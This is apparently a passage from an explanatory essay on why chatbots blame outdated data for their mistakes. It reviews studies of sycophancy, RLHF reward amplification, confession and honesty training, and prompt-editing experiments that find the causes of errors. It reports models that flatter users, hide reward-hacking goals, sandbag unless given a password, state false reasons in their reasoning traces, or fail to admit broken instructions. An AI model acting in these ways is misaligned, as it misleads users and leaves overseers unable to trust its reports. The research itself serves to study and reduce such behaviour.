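Developers may also teach the excuse directly. They have good reason to tell a model its cutoff, because otherwise it may present old facts as current. The experiment with OLMo 2 showed that example conversations can teach a model what to write about its own date. But it didn't test whether a model that has learned to mention its cutoff also does so after unrelated errors, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

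To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same examples, but add replies to one copy's training that mention the cutoff when a question concerns recent events. They would then challenge both copies about arithmetic. If only the copy trained on those replies blamed its data for a wrong sum, it would have carried the remark over from questions about recent events to arithmetic, where outdated data cannot explain a mistake. Researchers could train a third copy on the same replies plus examples in which a chatbot admits an arithmetic mistake without mentioning its data, to see whether the contrast prevents this.

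### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues also examined the data behind preference training, using an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the choice. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features.

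But agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the same dataset and two others, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and many comparisons were ties. The largest preferences for validation often came where agreement was appropriate, as when a user rejects 74. These results are evidence against the idea that preference data generally teach flattery, but some subjects or ways of collecting ratings may still encourage it.

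Both analyses concern agreement rather than excuses. Raters might prefer "My data may be outdated" to an unexplained error because it sounds informative, or they might find it evasive, as Davis did.

### When training amplifies agreement

A small bias among raters could fade or grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions for each. In the kind of preference training they analyse, developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of replies. They then train the chatbot to write replies with a high reward, *r*, without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

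Let *A* be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(*A*, e<sup>β*r*</sup>) / E[e<sup>β*r*</sup>],

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to have a higher e<sup>β*r*</sup>. If training pushes only gently, the condition is simpler, because agreement grows when agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

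Suppose a user wrongly insists on 76, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If the rewards are swapped, β = 1 lowers agreement to 8%. The original model's confidence also matters. If it agrees only once in 1,000 replies, rewarding agreement with β = 1 raises that to about three in 1,000. This may partly explain why models that often give in to users on hard puzzles rarely do so on the capital of France.

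When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections have a higher average reward, because the exponential gives the highest rewards much more weight.

The rewards depend on the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues take the probability *p* that raters prefer a particular agreeing reply to a particular correction, and average ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] over all such pairs. They show that agreeing replies get the higher average reward exactly when the result is positive, provided that the reward model can represent the raters' preferences. An agreeing reply can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower reward than corrections do on average. For example, if raters prefer it to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, especially convincing one only 1% of the time, the result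 is about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with the reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

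They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The more replies they chose from, the more often the chosen reply agreed with the user on prompts where the reward models favoured agreement, and the less often it did on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain as an estimate for commercial chatbots, because the researchers had instructed the model to agree with the user or correct them, and companies may use quite different reward models.

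The formula holds for any feature of a reply, so *A* could also be 1 when a reply blames outdated data. Researchers could take an apology followed by the correct answer, 75, and vary only the stated cause: outdated data, an addition error, an admission that the cause is unknown, or no mention of a cause. If reward models gave the outdated-data version the highest score, preference training would tend to make that excuse more common. This test would take little compute because it needs no new training.

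Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a chatbot agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 20%. The researchers did not test the remedy in training. To use it, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement. A penalty for false excuses would be even harder to apply, because developers would need to know which errors old data had really caused.

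### Warmer replies and more errors

Training can make a model agree with users more even without data on people's preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their content, and trained five models to imitate them. They asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. When users added a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the difference was 11 points.

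The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so training on rewritten replies was not harmful in itself. With one exception, the warm models performed about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not lost much general ability either.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. Warmth and honesty may often conflict in people's conversations, or raters may reward warmth over correctness. They tested neither explanation, and they did not record how the warm models explained their errors. An excuse can soften an admission, so warmth training may make excuses more common, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

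### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

Even if developers removed the source of the excuse, a chatbot would still have to write something when a user asks why it was wrong. OpenAI sets out rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec, and it writes in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) that it wants its models to follow such rules and report truthfully on their actions. Developers also want their models to be pleasant. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI aims for "empathetic" models and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. A rule that requires truthful reports can settle which aim comes first, but it can't give a model information it lacks about its error.

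OpenAI's *confessions* are an attempt to train such reports. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in three steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual mixture of signals, including correctness and helpfulness, determines the reward for the answer.
2. A system message then asks for a report. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
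3. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

Admitting a broken instruction therefore does not lower the model's reward, even if hiding it in the answer had raised that reward. In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences with those word counts, but some of the labels are wrong. In its report, the model admits that the letter does not meet the requirement.

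OpenAI estimates an average probability of 4.4% that the model breaks an instruction and does not admit it, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This seems to be a share of all replies, not just of those that broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its replies, for example, it would fail to admit this in 22% of those cases.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and admit to a violation it didn't commit. OpenAI includes these false admissions as a category but gives no average rate for them. In another of its experiments, a weaker model that was easy to fool scored both the answers and the reports. The main model learned to write answers that fooled the weaker model, but its reports became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. A model that confessed to everything would do the same, so the rate of false admissions is needed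 to interpret the result.

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed violations came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model had not recognised. If a model mistakes 1,682 for the answer to 47 × 36, it will honestly report that its answer is correct. Honesty training can change what a model reports about errors it has recognised, but it doesn't help the model find errors.

A confession also reports whether an answer broke an instruction, which is easier than reporting why it did. The model's reasoning trace for the letter includes a remark that counting words by hand is hard and a decision to approximate. The published excerpt of its report describes a failed attempt to alternate the word counts, which is true but leaves out the decision to approximate.

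OpenAI suggests that training works because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge. This is plausible for word counts, which a judge can check against the letter. It is less plausible for the cause of an error, because "My training data may be outdated" is easy to write, and a judge who sees only the conversation often can't refute it.

### Training on admissions of dishonesty

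Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, trained Claude models on examples of honest answers and admissions. In one example, a system prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults, and the assistant assures a driver that a grinding brake is normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the assistant apologises and admits that it played down the danger. The cause of the bad advice is known here because the instruction is in the system prompt.

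They tested this training in five settings where Claude models gave false answers despite evidence that they had the correct information. The training raised the average rate of honest replies from 27% to 52%, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, had a clearly smaller effect.

One setting resembles the problem of false excuses. Earlier researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and to give false explanations for doing so. After honesty training, the model answered honestly about its goals 36% of the time, compared with 10% with a prompt alone.

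Even a revealing answer could contain doubtful claims. With both honesty training and an honesty prompt, the model admitted recommending chocolate whether or not it suited the recipe. It also said it had been instructed to "maintain an air of mystery", but the prompt printed with the conversation doesn't include that instruction. The model had been trained to hide its goal, so the claim may be a loose description of that training or an invention.

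Another test model had learned to solve mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. Wang and colleagues had this model continue its conversations by writing both the user's next message and its own reply. Its continuations included an admission of error after 77% of incorrect solutions and 40% of correct ones. If 20% of its solutions were wrong, an admission would raise the chance of an error only from 20% to about 32%.

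If every example in honesty training shows a justified accusation, as in the conversation about brakes, a model could learn to accept any accusation, which would make this problem worse. There is some evidence against this. When Wang and colleagues used the models to detect lies, most flagged only about 5% of answers to ordinary questions. But the researchers quoted each conversation to the model and asked whether it contained false statements, which is different from a user accusing the model of lying. Quoting also worked better than asking about the previous answer in the same conversation.

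### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Training a model to explain why it was wrong requires many errors whose causes researchers have tested. Planted hints produce some of these errors, but they cover only a few kinds of influence. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues look for the causes of mistakes and other odd behaviour that arise without such hints.

The researchers run a model 30 times on each prompt and have Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour that recurs. Most of the prompts come from real conversations. Claude then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Finally, it judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting running the model under study.

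One case is the random-number program with the parameters *max* and *min*. Called as randomNum(10, 2), it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 runs. After Claude renamed *max* and *min* to *a* and *b*, the error occurred in 1 of 30. Other edits narrow down the cause:

| Change to the prompt | Runs with the wrong range |
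|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| *max* and *min* become *a* and *b* | 3% |
| Only *max* becomes *a* | 17% |
| Only *min* becomes *offset* | 7% |
| *max* and *min* become *upper* and *lower* | 57% |
| The function appears without the surrounding program | 93% |
| A comment explains what the two parameters do | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs | 43% |

Gemma makes this error mostly when a pair of parameter names suggests the limits of a range. It presumably learned from its training data that *max* usually means an upper limit, so the data probably contributed to the error. But the age of the data wasn't a cause, because renaming the parameters nearly removed the error without changing the data. If Gemma had blamed outdated data, this experiment would have disproved that explanation.

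Claude's report on the case also lists reluctance to point out a bug as a refuted cause. That conclusion is too strong, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues avoid relying on such judgements by scoring predictions only against the measured effects of edits. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They leave out the results in between.

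The same method can expose a false reason in a reasoning trace. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It included *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 runs, and in its trace the model gave the show's popularity as its reason. When the show was moved to the end of the list, the model included it in only 4 of 30 runs. The shoppers who chose stockings by position gave the same kind of explanation.

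### Why tools that read internal states did not help

Editing prompts takes many runs, so it would be useful to read the cause directly from the model's internal states. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for doing this. One answers questions about these states, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third lists the active features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, with or without one of the tools.

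None of the tools improved Claude's predictions. For Gemma, Claude scored a true claim higher than a false one 81.4% of the time without a tool and between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time with one. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse.

The main problem was that the tools showed what was in the model's states but rarely what caused what. In 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions stated the causal link in only three. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of a different tool in the prompt. The descriptions of its internal states mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Claude wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

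These tools have worked better on models that researchers trained to hide an unusual behaviour, such as keeping a secret word. The secret stands out because it appears in the model's states but not in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary error, however, is usually in the prompt, along with many things that had no effect. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read the model's states, so their result does not apply to methods that change those states.

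### Training models to predict and to explain

The tested edits can also serve as training examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. They used the reports from the investigations to train separate copies of both models to explain their behaviour in free text.

Training to predict carried over to new conversations, a different source of prompts and planted hints, none of which it had targeted. On new investigations, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations. Training to explain gave mixed results.

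One test makes the difference especially clear. Users described a personal dispute, gave their own opinion and asked who was in the wrong. In half of the cases the opinion had changed the model's verdict, and in the other half the model would have given the same verdict anyway. The table shows how often each model identified the opinion as decisive:

| Model and task | Opinion changed the verdict: before training | After training | Opinion made little difference: before training | After training |
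|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, predicting | 100% | 82% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, explaining | 1% | 84% | 1% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, predicting | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, explaining | 0% | 61% | 0% | 31% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations named the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it had not, so a reader would learn almost nothing from them about what caused the verdict. The smaller model's predictions were much more informative. The larger model's explanations were somewhat informative. Its predictions raised no false alarms, but they missed 89% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

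Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. Explanations written before training made no difference. Those written after training helped weaker models but made stronger models' predictions worse, because the explanations named specific edits with confidence and were often wrong about them.

Even the successful training produced no sign of introspection. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about the behaviour of one of them, that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. Both models seem to have learned general patterns of how a model behaves from the data.

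### Better explanations or better-sounding ones

A model trained on good explanations may learn what they sound like without learning how to find a cause. Results from Qwen3-8B support this objection, because training taught it to blame the user's opinion whether or not it had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also found that training models to write a full report, with experiments and rejected causes, had no consistent advantage over training them to write a short paragraph.

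However, when an investigation had found a single clear trigger, all the models trained to explain became more likely to mention it. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same process produced both the training examples and the answers used for scoring, so the models might have learned which causes the investigator tends to report.

Several tests would separate real improvement from better wording:

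- Researchers can include matched cases in which a plausible cause had no effect and count how often the model still names it.
- They can ask a strong model to predict the effects of edits with and without the explanation, and then run the edits.
- They can leave a whole kind of cause out of training, such as misleading names in computer code, and test the model on it afterwards.
- If people or models judge the explanations, someone can first rewrite them all in the same tone and at the same length, so that fluency cannot affect the scores.

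After training, a model should stop blaming outdated data for a wrong sum or an invented citation, but it should still do so when it names Argentina as the reigning football champion because its training ended before the 2026 World Cup. A drop in how often the model blames outdated data would not be enough to show this, because it could have learned never to mention its data.
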